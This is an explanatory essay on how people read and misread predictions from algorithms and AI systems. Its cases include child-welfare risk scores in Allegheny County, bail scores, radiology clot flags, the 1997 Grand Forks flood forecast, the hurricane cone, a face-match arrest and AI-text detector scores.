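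This habit can lead people to use an AI for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, participants chose again and again whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw whether the answer was right. On easy problems people succeeded 78% of the time, on hard ones 23%, and the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 such choices, participants decided who should answer ten new problems of each kind:

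| Decision | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Easy problems to people, hard ones to the AI | 14.4 |
| All problems to the AI | 13.2 |
| All problems to people | 10.1 |

When the AI had a name, typed out its answers and seemed to act like a person, 55% of participants chose the best plan and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", those figures were 73% and 15%. Each group had only about 60 people, and the two versions differed in several ways, so we can't tell which humanlike feature led to worse choices. In this case, giving the AI too much also led to a fairly small loss of 1.2 answers out of 20, whereas participants would have lost 4.3 by not using it at all.

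Projection can also drive people away from a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. The answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while a discussion of baby food brands is bizarre. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to articles on parenting, compared with 39% after seeing bizarre ones.

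Only about 15 parents (3.3%) went on to use the chatbot after seeing understandable mistakes, and about 6 (1.3%) after seeing bizarre ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but the parents saw only its failures. When Dewey gave a reply about baby food to a question about car seats, it had only matched the question to the wrong answer, whereas the same reply from a person would suggest that they had not listened or did not understand the subject.

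## Records of predictions used in child protection, courts and hospitals

Records of daily work cover professionals whose mistakes can harm someone. Researchers who study these records lack two advantages of an experiment, where they choose what people see and usually know the right answer. One of the most studied systems is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate.

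### How the Allegheny score works

In Allegheny County, people who suspect that a child is in danger call a county hotline. The law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, which was the case for 17% of reports in 2015, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). For other reports, a hotline worker makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides whether to investigate. They investigated 48% of these reports between April 2010 and May 2016, before the county introduced a predictive tool. Staff could already look up county records on everyone named in a report, including mental health care, drug treatment and earlier child protection cases, but they had little time to read them and no consistent way to weigh them. The tool condenses such records into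 a score from 1 to 20.

The first version, which the county used until November 2018, contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The tool turned each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, then displayed the highest rank across both models and all the children in the report (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*).

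Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, give an example with two children. The first child ranks 1 for another report and 15 for foster care, and the second ranks 10 and 3. The worker sees only a 15 on the screen and can't tell which child or event it refers to. Of the children in reports from 2010 to 2014, 49% were reported again within two years, and 9% entered foster care. A 15 for another report therefore meant a much higher probability than a 15 for foster care.

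Taking the highest of several ranks also pushes scores up. A single rank would be 15 or more 30% of the time, but the highest of six unrelated ranks, from two models and three children, would be 15 or more 88% of the time. Siblings' ranks are closely related, so the real effect was smaller. Still, it probably helps explain why about six in ten children in Cheng and colleagues' data fell in the band from 15 to 20, which the screen labelled high risk. If any child's foster care rank was 18 or more, the screen displayed an instruction to investigate, which staff had to follow unless a supervisor overrode it and documented the reasons.

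The second version, which replaced the first in December 2018, dropped welfare records, added birth records and took account of the broad type of allegation. Its score rated a child's risk of removal from home within two years, from low to high. But a hotline worker has to judge whether someone should visit the child now. A teenager with a long record of contact with the county may be likely to enter foster care eventually but safe this week, and a small child with no record may be in immediate danger.

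The target also depends partly on the county's own actions. A worker told researchers that the agency's involvement raises the risk of removal, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children". In the county's older data, 13% of the children it investigated entered foster care within two years, compared with 5% of those it did not investigate. Workers may have chosen to investigate the children at greater risk, or investigations may have led to removals that would not otherwise have happened. The two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

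### What hotline workers thought the score meant

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine hotline workers and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Most knew little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. The county had deliberately told them little, because it feared they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

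The workers experimented instead. They would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before they ran the tool, or run it twice, with and without one relative, to see what changed. Their conclusions were often right, but not always:

| What workers believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children raise the score | Correct |
| More people in a report raise the score | Partly correct: more parents or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
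| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct: records of substance abuse raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records no longer counted |
| The allegation makes no difference (some workers) | Wrong since 2018, when the model began to use the broad type of allegation |

The last mistake could lead a worker to count a drug allegation twice. One worker knew that allegations affected the score, and tried not to go "super crazy on allegations" if entering them might raise it unfairly.

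Some of the workers' reasons for overriding the tool resembled Meehl's broken leg. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records linked the child to the father. The worker knew for certain that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, which removed most of the danger his record suggested. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behavior by a visiting relative the tool had no data on.

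Custody disputes are harder to judge. Workers described parents who reported each other repeatedly until the score became high. They discounted these scores because the calls came from the quarrel and not from any danger to the child. But one of the two models in the tool's first version predicted further reports, and parents who keep reporting each other will probably do it again. A high score for such a family could be an accurate prediction of further reports but a poor guide to whether the child was safe, so a worker could be right to override it even if the prediction was accurate.

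Workers generally disregarded middling scores, roughly 10 to 14, because they did not know what to make of them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found the same habit in verbatim transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in between. A middling score can still be informative. If families with a certain kind of allegation usually score 17, a score of 12 is a reason to worry somewhat less about a family with that kind of allegation.

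When a score differed from their own view, the caseworkers in the transcripts attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on history and ignorance of context, and they seldom changed their decision. Wildeman calls this rationalizing, but found no resistance to algorithms on principle. The caseworkers' criticism may also be true, since a tool built from old records does rely on history, but it is hard to know whether that matters for the family under discussion.

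People's accounts of their own reasoning are not always reliable either. One Allegheny worker told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the worker change a recommendation from not investigating to investigating after seeing a high score, although it was too low to trigger the instruction to investigate. Others said they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgement because they did not want to override it too often, since managers discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. A record of agreement can therefore reflect pressure from managers rather than trust in the prediction.

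### When the tool displayed wrong scores

Between August 2016 and December 2017, a technical fault made the tool treat some entries in the county's records as zero, so it displayed wrong scores for some families, though most errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports on which staff had a free choice. They could then compare families whose displayed scores were similar but whose correct scores differed.

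| Families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of investigated families who then received services |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All others | About 30% | 15% |

Workers investigated the underestimated families about twice as often as the other group, although they would have investigated both groups at the same rate if they had followed the screen. In the most serious cases, where the correct score would have triggered the instruction to investigate, they investigated roughly the same share of families whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster care rank was more than 12 points too low.

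The last column of the table suggests these were sensible decisions. A different caseworker visits the family and decides whether to offer services, and Kawakami and colleagues report that this caseworker doesn't see the score. The wrong score shown to the hotline worker is therefore unlikely to have influenced the caseworker directly.

This is good evidence that people can protect a system against faulty data, but weaker evidence for local knowledge of the kind in Meehl's example. The workers could open the county's records and read the correct entries that the tool had turned into zeros, so they may have used only information that a working tool would have used too. Some may also have used what the caller told them, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two sources.

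The gap between 60% and 30% also doesn't show that anyone spotted an error, because workers who never looked at the score would produce the same gap. Judging each family from the records and the call, they would investigate more of the families with alarming records, which are the families with high recalculated scores. Other evidence suggests that workers did look at the score. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, but among families whose recalculated score would have triggered the instruction to investigate, the share rose from 58% to 71%. Workers seem to have given the score some weight without letting it replace their own judgment.

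Staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only at the top of the scale, where staff investigated 66% of all families for whom the screen displayed the instruction and 57% of those for whom it appeared by mistake.

The recalculated score is itself a prediction of further reports and foster care, so a worker who departed from it may have been right. Some details had also changed by the time of the recalculation, such as which adult the staff had identified as the perpetrator, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault. The workers had learned the job before they had a score to look at. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine hotline workers said they had never done the job without the tool, and nobody knows whether those four would catch the same errors.

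### Racial gaps with and without workers

Cheng and colleagues examined what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. Among reports on which staff had a choice between August 2016 and May 2018, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the decisions workers actually made with the tool was 9 points.

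The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as several identification numbers for one child, and sent them a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Gap in the first analysis |
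|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |

The corrected figures still show a gap between the tool alone and workers using the tool, but almost no difference between workers before and after the county introduced it. Workers reduced a disparity that the tool would have caused if the county had automated its decisions, which it never did.

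A smaller gap also doesn't prove good judgement. If workers had followed the tool for half of the children and tossed a coin for the rest, the gap would have fallen from 17.9 points to about 9. The interviews suggest that workers instead narrowed it by discounting the scores of families who had a lot of contact with public agencies, because they thought the tool scored these families too high. Such contact is more common among Black families. Cheng and colleagues watched a worker recommend against an investigation despite a score of 20, because the child was already in custody and a visit to the family would have achieved nothing. Five workers also said that they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. A difference in rates can be justified if one group of children is in greater danger, so the gap alone can't show which decisions were fair.

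The correction reversed the comparison of accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the tool for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. A decision to investigate counted as right if the child entered foster care within two years or if someone reported the child again within two months. By that standard, a visit that solved a family's problems would count as a mistake. Stapleton and colleagues compared the exercise to judging "a player's performance at a game they are not actually playing" and concluded that they could not say whether the tool or the workers were more accurate.

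### A randomized trial of a similar tool

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring whether children came to harm. It reports a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, of a tool by the same developers in another county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

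When the tool was available, 21% fewer children later went to hospital with an injury, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Hospital records come from outside the child protection agency, so they are a better measure of harm than foster care or further reports. Racial, ethnic and income gaps in harm also narrowed, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 4% of the children were Black.

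With the tool, teams investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so the benefit did not come from following the scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the tool talked more about family structure and recent changes in the home, which the score did not cover. The score came from past records that the workers could already read, so it may have saved them from searching through a family's history and left more time for the current allegation. If so, the tool had the opposite effect to the one the INSEAD paper reports for radiologists, who used a patient's history less when they could see a prediction.

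Grimon and Mills offer another reason why departing from the score might help. The tool estimates how much danger a child is in, while the team wants to know how much a visit would reduce it. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of harm that a visit would lower only to 38%, because the county knows the family well and has already tried everything. Another has a 15% risk that a visit would lower to 5%. A team with time for one visit should choose the second child, although the tool ranks the first higher. In the records, that choice would look like a mistake, as if the team had ignored a clear warning.

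Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, which would be a case of complementarity. They had to calculate this comparison because the law and practical limits ruled out a trial group in which the tool made the decisions. The setting was also favourable, because the workers knew what went into the score, had information that it lacked and discussed each case as a group.

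The evidence from Allegheny itself is less direct. Grimon and Mills describe two studies that compared the county before and after it introduced the tool. Both found smaller racial disparities in the agency's interventions, but the studies' findings on children's welfare were less clear. A trial of a similar tool at a third agency found slightly shorter meetings and some change in who was investigated, but the pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on children.

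### Judges who override risk scores

American judges often see a risk score or a recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It is hard to assess whether judges are right to override these, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date or commit a new crime.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 of them and detains 20. Of the 80, eight commit a new crime. If the judge chose the 20 at random, about two of them would have committed a new crime had they been released, and the other 18 were detained needlessly. If the judge noticed something that the algorithm missed, perhaps ten would have. The court's records are the same in both cases, with eight new crimes among those released and none among those detained.

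Researchers can sometimes get around this if a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the behavior of people released by lenient judges gives some idea of what those detained by strict judges would have done if released. Using this to evaluate overrides still requires assumptions, because two judges who release the same number of people may not release the same kinds of people.

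Grimon and Mills cite work on bail judges by the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that people who keep the final say often make questionable overrides, but also that experts can partly correct an algorithm's biases by using context and considering goals the algorithm leaves out. These conclusions can both be true because judges differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report wide agreement that risk scores have changed pretrial detention less than their supporters hoped, largely because some judges follow the recommendations and others don't.

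Human discretion can widen or narrow the racial gap that an algorithm's recommendations would produce. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more racially unequal bail decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, and more unequal ones than judges had made before they had it. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers' departures from the tool narrowed the gap it would have produced.

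Maryland had a fault similar to Allegheny's, in that people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence for a crime. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but for violent offenses they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly lenient. The Allegheny hotline workers showed the opposite pattern and mostly corrected scores that were too low. The share of errors people catch in one direction is therefore a poor guide to the share they catch in the other.

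### Flags for blood clots in the lungs

Hospitals keep better records of what happens afterwards, because patients sometimes return. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists at one American health system read between 2012 and 2024. Doctors ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. From August 2019, the system's hospitals gradually introduced software that flags scans on which it detects a clot. A flag moves the scan to the top of the queue and brings up an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

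On average, radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it left unflagged. Out of every 1,000 scans, the AI alone found a clot on 17, and the radiologist alone found one on 16. Only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so there are far more unflagged scans, and a similar number of disagreements is a smaller share of them. The difference in agreement rates therefore doesn't show that radiologists trusted the AI more when it found nothing.

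Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed about level. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest several explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' later results that the flags were usually right, which would mean they had neglected the AI at first. They may have stopped checking flags carefully, which would be automation bias. Or they may have worried about liability if they rejected a flag and the patient died. The software's interface also improved during this time, and hospitals joined at different times.

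Other records do little to narrow this down. If nothing else changed, a fall from 30% to 12% would add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot didn't visibly change, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a two-point rise would be hard to see. Death rates also stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring but can't show whether individual diagnoses were right.

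Many radiologists who agreed with a flag would probably have diagnosed the same clot without it. The typical radiologist had already opened the scan before 99.7% of alerts appeared, and moved the cursor over only about a third of the alerts.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. Those who looked at a moderate share of alerts agreed with 91% of flags, while those who looked at the fewest and those who looked at the most both agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that these last two groups disagreed for opposite reasons, the first because they bypassed the AI and the second because they examined it critically. Some of the extreme rejection rates may also be due to chance. In the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans, the typical one read only seven. With about one flag among those scans, the rejection rate would be either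 0% or 100%.

Later scans do not reliably show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the later scan in 54% of cases. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, but clots can also shrink or dissolve, especially with treatment. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of later scans. Only 3.8% of all patients had another scan within 30 days, and doctors presumably chose those whose condition was unclear or getting worse. The published percentages also suggest that the 54% is based on only about 48 patients.

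The opposite disagreement is just as hard to interpret. When a radiologist had rejected the model's flag and the patient had another scan, the model and a radiologist both found a clot on the new scan 31% of the time, and neither did 65% of the time. The first radiologist may have missed those clots, or they may have formed between scans. This group was even smaller, probably 26 patients.

### Why overrides alone cannot reveal misreading

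Suppose that an AI flags 1,000 scans and that radiologists reject 120 of them, the 12% of the later years. These are three of the ways in which that could happen:

| What the radiologists do | False flags | False flags rejected | Real clots missed | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject exactly the false flags | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject flags without regard to whether they are right | 120 | 14 | 106 | 106 |
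| Reject only the most obvious false flags | 300 | 120 | 0 | 180 |

The radiologists in the first row are perfect. Those in the second row miss 106 clots and treat 106 patients who have none. Those in the third row defer too much. A hospital that counted only overrides would record an override rate of 12% for all three groups. It couldn't tell them apart by setting a target for that rate, such as the one Allegheny's workers suspected their managers of having.

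Knowing the outcomes would separate good decisions from bad ones, but it would not show which workers had misread the score. Suppose two hotline workers see a score of 12 and both decide against an investigation. One thinks it means a 12% chance of abuse. The other knows it is a rank, and that the father whose record raised it is in jail. Their decisions look equally good if the child is safe, and equally bad if a child in similar circumstances later comes to harm, even though only the second worker had a sound reason.

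Researchers can't tell them apart without knowing what each worker believed the number meant and what else the worker knew. Interviews and transcripts can provide some of this information, though people may give reasons that didn't affect their decision. It would also help to record the worker's own judgement before the score appears, because the final decision combines that judgement with the score. Workers at the Allegheny hotline already form a view before they run the tool, so the county could record these judgements without changing the order of work. Someone would still have to define a correct decision, because a worker can keep a child safe tonight even if their judgement differs from a model's accurate prediction of foster care within two years.

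## Documented cases of misread flood, hurricane, face-match and AI-text predictions

After a flood wrecked Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997, an official review team asked people who had used the river forecasts what they thought the numbers meant. Inquiries, lawsuits and news reports sometimes record how people understood a prediction, which hospital and hotline records rarely do. They can also show how the prediction changed between the model and the person who acted on it.

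### The 49-foot flood forecast in Grand Forks

In late February 1997, the US National Weather Service published two predictions for the Red River's crest, its highest level that spring, at Grand Forks and neighboring East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The river would reach 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if a normal amount fell. The higher figure was roughly a median, since the river had reached or passed the higher prediction in six of the 12 years with such outlooks, according to *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the agency's official review.

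Many people instead took the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. Others thought the crest would be exactly 49 feet. Roger Pielke, who interviewed local decision makers that May, found that those who allowed for error put the error anywhere between 1 and 6 feet. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page from the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, quotes his analysis, including a line from the *Grand Forks Herald* of April 8 that experts were still forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest".

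The forecasts described their uncertainty only in general words, without numbers. City officials added 3 feet to the forecast of 49 and prepared for 52, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). Records of earlier floods suggested errors of about 10%, or 5 feet. If we treat 5 feet as one standard deviation of a normal distribution around 49 feet, the river had about a 27% chance of rising above 52 feet. To cut that risk to 5%, the cities would have had to prepare for about 57 feet.

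Many residents' memories of the record 1979 flood made the misreading worse. The weather service had forecast 49 feet that year, and the river had crested at 48.8. These residents concluded that the forecasts were precise, although one accurate forecast is weak evidence of how large the errors usually are. They also knew that the city had survived 48.8 feet, so another 0.2 feet did not sound alarming. The forecasters had expected a figure above the record to convey urgency.

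Repeating the forecast made it seem even more precise. On April 5 and 6, a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation. The weather service kept citing 49 feet until April 14, when it had worked out what the storm meant for the river. It also dropped the words "with normal precipitation", because more than the normal amount had already fallen. Someone who heard the same number before and after the blizzard could reasonably conclude that the forecasters had allowed for the storm and that it made no difference. People who grew more confident with each bulletin were counting the same evidence again.

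The official timetable from the National Weather Service shows how late the forecast changed:

| Date in April 1997 | River level | Forecast crest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.1 feet | 49 feet |
| 13 | 42.8 feet | 49 feet |
| 14 | 43.7 feet | 50 feet |
| 17, midday | 49.6 feet | 50 to 50.5 feet |
| 17, evening | 50.9 feet | 51.5 to 52 feet |
| 18, morning | 52.0 feet | 53 feet |
| 18, evening | 52.6 feet | about 54 feet |

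The levees failed on April 18, at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet. The river crested at 54.4 feet four days later. The flood caused about $3.6 billion of damage in the two cities, though nobody in the area died as a direct result.

Even someone who understood the outlook perfectly would have started from a figure 5 feet too low. Forecasters use a rating curve to convert a river's flow into a height, but they had no measurements at Grand Forks above 48.8 feet, so they had to guess how the curve continued. The US Army Corps of Engineers had a curve that turned out to be more accurate, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand. The forecast then rose in small steps, and the people building the levees kept adding "just one more foot" until it was too late to move their resources elsewhere.

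If officials had known that the river had an even chance of passing 49 feet, they might still have been able to plan which areas to give up, as Fargo did when it sacrificed certain streets to save others. Grand Forks and East Grand Forks instead tried to save every neighborhood. Residents responded to a clearer message. Flood insurance sales rose sharply after a weather service official said in March that the region would see "more water than you've ever seen before".

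### The hurricane cone

When a hurricane approaches the United States, forecasters publish a map with a white cone that starts at the storm and widens along its predicted path. The cone shows where the storm's center may go over the next five days. The National Hurricane Center (2026) explains that it draws a circle around each predicted position and joins the circles to form the cone. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the center's forecast errors from the previous five years, so the storm's center ends up outside the circle about a third of the time.

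The cone uses the same set of circles for every Atlantic storm in 2026, regardless of the storm's size. The circle for the forecast three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles (about 109 miles). The winds of a large hurricane can reach much further from its center than that, and the sea can flood a coast that the center never crosses.

As Hurricane Charley approached Florida in 2004, the thin black line down the middle of the forecast cone passed over Tampa Bay from early on August 12 until late the next morning. The map issued at 2 p.m. on August 13 moved the line about 100 miles south, and less than two hours later the storm struck Punta Gorda, in Charlotte County, with winds of 145 miles per hour. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, describe how residents of the county had treated Charley as a threat to Tampa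 rather than to themselves, although the county had been inside the cone for four days.

In the coastal zones at greatest risk, 53% of people around Tampa Bay evacuated, compared with 31% in southwest Florida, which includes Charlotte County. About half of those who stayed in the southwest said in a government survey that they would have left if the storm had seemed to be heading straight for them. But the line on the map marked the forecasters' best single estimate of the storm's path, so someone who understood the map might also have worried more in Tampa than in Punta Gorda. People also stay because they have no transport, own pets or fear looters. Broad and colleagues therefore do not claim that misreading the map decided who evacuated.

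Two local television meteorologists saw on radar that Hurricane Charley had left its predicted path, and they told viewers several hours before the official forecasters mentioned the change.

In September 2022, Hurricane Ian hit Lee County, just south of Charlotte County. Lee County ordered an evacuation on September 27. Tropical-storm-force winds reached the coast at about 11 that night, and the hurricane came ashore the next afternoon. Storm surge, the seawater a storm pushes onto land, killed 41 people, 36 of them in Lee County, according to the National Hurricane Center's report.

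Officials defended the timing by pointing to the cone. Cecil Pendergrass, who chaired the county commission, said that 72 hours before the storm "we still were not in the cone". Reyes (2022), in *Most of Florida’s Lee County wasn’t in the cone*, checked the eight forecasts issued on September 25. Most of the county was outside the cone that day, but all eight cones included Cayo Costa, the island in Lee County where Ian later came ashore.

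The defense would be weak even if the whole county had been outside the cone, because the cone shows the likely path of the storm's center, not the risk of surge. Lee County's emergency plan called for an evacuation if there was a 10% chance of a 6-foot surge. By September 26, many areas of Cape Coral and Fort Myers had a 10% to 40% chance of a surge above 6 feet, as Reyes notes from reporting by *The New York Times*. The county had the right forecast and a sensible rule for using it, but its officials justified their decision with the cone.

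It is less certain that the cone caused the delay. Officials gave this explanation after the deaths, when they had a reason to blame the forecast. The local television station Fox 4 reported in its series *The evacuation investigation* that the county had also received surge predictions and worst-case scenarios from September 23 onward. The public broadcaster WGCU (2022) described another possible cause, the county's "just-in-time" approach to evacuation, which could lead officials to wait even if they understood the cone. The county manager, Roger Desjarlais, maintained that the order had come on time and said that the experts who disagreed "weren't here".

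Some residents also seem to have misread the forecasts. According to Axios' *How Hurricane Ian caught so many off guard* (2022), survivors in Lee County said they had thought the hurricane's core was going to Tampa, although forecasters had warned people not to focus on the center line.

A survey suggests that such mistakes are widespread, but its percentages should be read with caution. Evans, Broad and colleagues, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty” Graphic*, showed the map to 2,847 Florida residents in 2019. On a true-or-false question, 48% answered that areas outside the cone were not predicted to suffer damage, but random guessing would have produced nearly the same result. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly, compared with about 6% if everyone had guessed. Some respondents may also have been careless,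 since more people said they would be "most worried" about the letter D, for a tropical depression, than about M, for a major hurricane. The sample was also younger and better educated than the state as a whole.

Since about May 15, 2026, the map has shown storm watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast, as the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026) announced. Hatching now marks places with both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. Forecasters are also trying out a cone that should contain the storm's center 90% of the time. This would make it safer to treat the cone as the limit of where the center will go, but it would not help someone who thinks the cone marks the area of danger.

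### A "93% match" to a face

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never been to the city. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the arrest, gives the most detailed account, but it contains Dillon's allegations rather than a court's findings.

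A face recognition program turns a photograph into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of faces in a database, and lists the most similar ones. The similarity score measures how closely two templates match, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person. The program can return a list of lookalikes even if the person police want is not in the database.

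According to the complaint, a sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search with poor images, probably an officer's photographs of a screen showing the security footage. He emailed the result to the investigator, Scott O'Connell, who recorded "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon" in his notes. Dillon alleges that the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the program had returned, what their scores were, or how poor the images were. O'Connell copied the 93% into his application for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed the warrant.

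The size of the database matters as much as the score. Florida's FACES system, which the sheriff's office could use, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose only one in a million photographs of innocent people would score as high as Dillon's did. A search of the whole database would then find about 38 such photographs. Even if the database also held a photograph of the real culprit that scored as high, a photograph picked at random from this group would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of showing him.

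The police had other evidence that should have lowered the estimate further. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a "regular customer", which is unlikely for someone who lives 300 miles away. License plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. Dillon told O'Connell by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The complaint alleges that O'Connell left all of this out of the warrant application, so the judge could not weigh it against the match.

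The application did include a photo lineup, in which the manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Her choice was not independent of the program's match, because the program had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage. The other five photographs showed people who resembled Dillon, so he was probably the closest match to the man she remembered, whether or not he was guilty.

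Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness would pick the real offender 80% of the time, an innocent lookalike found by a face search 60% of the time, and an innocent person suspected for some other reason 10% of the time. Being picked then has a likelihood ratio of 8 for an ordinary suspect, but only 1.33 for a suspect found by a face search. Starting from the 1 in 40 chance above, a ratio of 8 would raise the probability that the face-search suspect is guilty to about 17%, but the correct ratio raises it only to about 3%.

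O'Connell may not have misread the 93% score. Dillon recalls him saying that he had compared the mugshot with the footage and was "convinced it was you", so the likeness may have persuaded him more than the score did. The complaint suggests he may have deliberately withheld the contrary evidence, which would be a different failing from misunderstanding a score. The judge was in a worse position to interpret the figure, but nobody has recorded what the judge took it to mean.

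Some police departments already had written policies against treating a match as an identification. The Jacksonville Beach police had a rule that results from FACES were "strictly investigative leads", but according to the complaint it did not specify what officers had to check before seeking a warrant. Orlando's police had a similar policy. *When technology gets it wrong*, by the campaign group Right on Crime, describes how officers there nevertheless put a man named Beau Burgess in a lineup based on a decades-old mugshot. A hotel employee picked him, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Detroit and Indiana go further and forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup.

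British police arrested Alvi Choudhury because of a false face match and held him for almost ten hours. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture, according to his solicitor, Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. O'Connell, by contrast, had spoken to Dillon only by phone.

### AI-text scores

Schools use Turnitin's software to check students' work. One of its tools displays the percentage of "qualifying text" that it identifies as likely to be AI-generated, according to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*. Qualifying text means sentences in paragraphs of longer prose, and excludes bullet points and tables. A teacher can easily mistake the percentage for the probability that a student cheated.

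Suppose a student hands in a 2,000-word report that is half prose and half tables and lists. If the detector flags 400 words of the prose, the score is 40%, although the flagged words make up only a fifth of the report. The score does not mean there is a 40% chance that the student used AI. The detector might have rated those 400 words as almost certain to be AI-written, or only as fairly likely. And if the teacher allowed AI for that part of the work, the student has broken no rule even if the detector is right about every flagged word.

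A guide to the score on the website Coruzant makes this mistake. It correctly describes the percentage as a share of the text, but then calls it "a probability estimate". Its table labels scores of 21–50% "some AI patterns detected" and scores of 80–100% "very likely AI-generated", and recommends a formal investigation for the higher range. Under this table, a student who copied a third of an essay from a chatbot would get a mild response, however strong the evidence, while a student who wrote their own essay would face an investigation if the detector wrongly flagged all of it. The guide is evidence that the misreading circulates, but it does not describe a teacher who acted on it or a student who was harmed by it.

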